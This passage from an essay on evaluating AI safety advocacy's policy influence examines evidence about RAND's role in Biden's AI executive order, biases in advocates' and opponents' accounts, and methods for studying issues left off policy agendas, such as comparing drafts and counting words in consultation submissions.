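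The most useful records on Biden's order are still closed. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public can request a president's papers only five years after he leaves office, which for Biden means January 2030, and he can keep some confidential advice closed for up to twelve years. The Commerce Department must answer requests sooner, but agencies may withhold internal drafts. For now, the released documents will overstate the role of people who dealt with agencies relative to those who dealt with the White House.

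Officials who give interviews usually understate what outsiders did for them. They like to think that they decided for themselves, and some have forgotten where an idea came from. Whether or not his old colleagues had influenced him, Buchanan would probably have said that he answered only to the president and senior White House staff, so that statement has a likelihood ratio near 1. Fairfield and Charman advise researchers to treat testimony as the fact that a particular person said something, and to estimate how likely that person was to say it under each explanation. An admission against the speaker's interest has a higher ratio. RAND's acknowledgement that it helped with the order is therefore stronger evidence than its spokesman's account of how small the help was.

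In *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (Schreckinger, 2023), Brendan Bordelon, the Politico reporter who broke the RAND story, told a colleague that Open Philanthropy's money had a "chilling effect". He said Washington thinkers who doubted the focus on existential risk were reluctant to say so on the record because the foundation was a prolific funder. This is plausible, and a reporter who makes such calls every week is well placed to notice it. But he understandably named nobody, and the claim is hard to test because, if it is true, the people who could confirm it have a reason to stay silent. A researcher could still try by interviewing people who no longer need the grants.

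Bordelon had also obtained a recording of a meeting at which RAND employees expressed worries about the organisation's work on AI. Because they were speaking to colleagues rather than the press, the recording is good evidence of what they feared, but it is evidence of what happened to the order only if they had worked on it.

### Why advocates can't measure themselves

Steven Teles, a political scientist, and Mark Schmitt, who had worked at a large foundation, wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2011 that all advocates have "profound incentives to overstate their own importance". They argued that even honest advocates would struggle to measure their influence, and compared two American campaigns to show why.

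Supporters of health care reform and of a cap-and-trade law on carbon emissions both spent years building coalitions, winning over parts of business and paying for publicity. Congress passed the health care law in 2010, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been mostly luck. If they are right, a foundation that studied only the health campaign would have learned to copy methods that had failed in the climate campaign.

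Advocacy is harder to measure than the work of a food bank, which can count the breakfasts it serves. An advocacy group may work for twenty years with nothing to show and then win in a month, and its opponents adapt to whatever worked last time. Teles and Schmitt also point out that the benefits spill over, as when one group's research helps another group's lawsuit. They advise funders to judge a whole portfolio of grants over many years, and to judge organisations by how well they adapt, instead of trying to score each campaign. They think this takes "trained judgment", like that of an intelligence analyst who learns something even from sources she knows are lying.

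They think asking an organisation's peers is the most valuable check and also the hardest to do well. Peers who compete for the same grants are too harsh, and peers who are friends are too generous. Both errors are likely in AI safety because the field is small, many of its members know one another, and for years most of them applied to one main funder.

Their advice is more useful to a foundation than to the public. A foundation can trust an evaluator it has known for ten years, but an outsider who wants to know whether RAND changed an executive order can't check that evaluator's judgement. An evaluator close enough to the network to hear the truth may also share its opinions. Another article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review offers a checklist of nine conditions for a campaign, from effective champions to good timing, as a complement to expert judgement. The checklist can help a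 funder choose between campaigns beforehand, but it can't show afterwards which campaigner caused the result.

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a mid-2026 essay by the head of CeSIA, a French AI safety think tank, is a rare public self-assessment. He declares his interest at the start and tells readers to discount his claims accordingly. He reports that, to his knowledge, CeSIA was the first organisation to present on loss of control at three major international institutions. Outsiders cannot check this because the presentations were private, and being first to raise a subject does not show that CeSIA changed anyone's mind.

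He also counts 40 members of the US Congress who have publicly discussed artificial general intelligence or loss of control, up from "a handful" in early 2023, and says the number has doubled about every 5.5 months. These figures are inconsistent, since five members in early 2023 would have become more than 700 by mid-2026 at that rate, and Congress has 535. The rate may describe only a recent stretch. Even a correct count would measure attention, which the newest models and the news about them could have raised without advocates' help.

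The essay's main bias is the opposite of the usual one, because its author wants funders to pay for more advocacy and so has a reason to stress how little politicians understand and how much remains undone. Advocates who are asking for money may exaggerate what their own group has achieved and play down what the whole movement has. These distortions don't cancel out, because a reader can't tell how large either is.

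### Hostile accounts

Opponents tend to overestimate purpose and coordination, inferring a plan from a grant, a friendship and a similar sentence. They also repeat one another, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. In December 2023, Politico reported "substantial" drafts from RAND. A day later, DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) turned this into a "critical role". Liberty Nation also cited the Politico report, as did Cruz when he wrote of an "outsized role" nine months later.

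These four accounts all depend on one reporter, so they are not four independent pieces of evidence. If Politico's story has a likelihood ratio of two, treating the accounts as independent would give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16, and raise a starting probability of 0.3 to 0.87. Treating the other three as repetition raises it only to 0.46. Cruz does add some weight, because he could have checked RAND's acknowledgement with RAND directly, but his letter cites Politico for that too.

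Opponents are still useful because they look for documents that nobody else wants to find. The Senate Commerce Committee letter of September 2024 asked anyone with relevant knowledge to contact Cruz's office and gave an address for whistleblowers. In January 2025 Cruz became the committee's chairman, which gave him far more power to demand records. No document proving a larger role for RAND appears to have come out since. This is a failed smoking-gun test, which weakens the claim only slightly. The committee may also have lost interest after Trump revoked the order.

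### Studying what never came up

In Collier's Holmes story, someone takes a racehorse from its stable at night and the dog does not bark. Holmes concludes that the dog knew the visitor, because he knows it normally barks at strangers. Researchers studying issues absent from an agenda also need to know what would normally have happened, and there are a few ways to find out.

One test is to compare places, as Crenson did with Gary and East Chicago. American states suit this because they share federal law and publish their bills, and many keep registers of lobbyists. A researcher could list the states where legislators proposed that frontier developers report incidents, and see whether advocacy groups had staff there. California and New York are poor test cases because AI companies and advocates are both concentrated there. Utah and Illinois are better because no leading laboratory has its headquarters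 in either. Legislators also copy bills from other states, so the researcher would have to check whether a proposal in Illinois arose independently or was copied from California's.

A second way to test the claim is to compare one government at two times. Fortune's *Trump’s AI policy team is on the cusp of implementing many Biden-era policies* (2026) reported in May that Trump, whose advisers had criticised Biden's AI safety efforts as burdensome, was considering an order to bring government and industry together on the subject. If an administration hostile to the safety network returned to similar questions, the network may only have made officials ask them sooner. The comparison is imperfect because the Commerce Department already had an institute from Biden's time, with staff and agreements with the companies, so the Trump administration still had advocates around it.

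Successive drafts of a policy can show that an issue was removed or demoted. The European Union published several drafts of its code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The first, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that developers should assess. The third, in March 2025, moved it from the compulsory list to a list of risks they might consider. Researchers can therefore establish that the issue was included and then demoted, which is more than they usually know about a missing issue. The drafts don't show who asked for the change. A researcher would need the written comments submitted between the two versions to find out. Comments from companies and safety advocates deserve equal attention, because both had reasons to prefer the shorter list. Comparable records for American executive orders aren't available until the archives open.

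Searching consultation responses takes less work. CeSIA collected the 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI and counted the words in them. "Cyber" appeared in 518, about a third. Only 32 discussed biological risks, 15 mentioned superintelligence and one mentioned "takeover". The same method works for any subject that might be missing, so a trade union could search for "dismissal". But a word count misses synonyms, so it could overlook a submission about losing control of AI systems that never uses the word "takeover". It also can't show why a word is missing. The essay attributes the omissions to ignorance and self-censorship, but some of the organisations will have thought about takeover and found it far-fetched.

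Comparing what the same people write in different documents can distinguish self-censorship from disbelief. The essay describes a joint submission that about ten groups made to an international consultation. Most of them had already signed a public call for "red lines" on AI, but their submission named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks. The groups feared that officials would dismiss the whole letter if it named a danger they doubted. CeSIA's head says he hesitated for two weeks, then declined to sign and sent his own submission. He also admits that CeSIA removed the page about risks from its website to look more institutional, which he now thinks was a mistake. His account is among the better evidence that advocates hold back demands, because he knew the drafting at first hand and had little to gain from admitting this. But it is one man's account, and he disagreed with the other groups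 about the text.

Groups could make later research much easier by depositing dated copies of their proposals with a library, under seal if they prefer, before an official draft exists. The Super Intelligence Force has not yet published its report on AI risk, so if RAND, OpenAI and the safety groups deposited what they are now sending its staff, a researcher in 2030 could run the hoop test on each of them in an afternoon.
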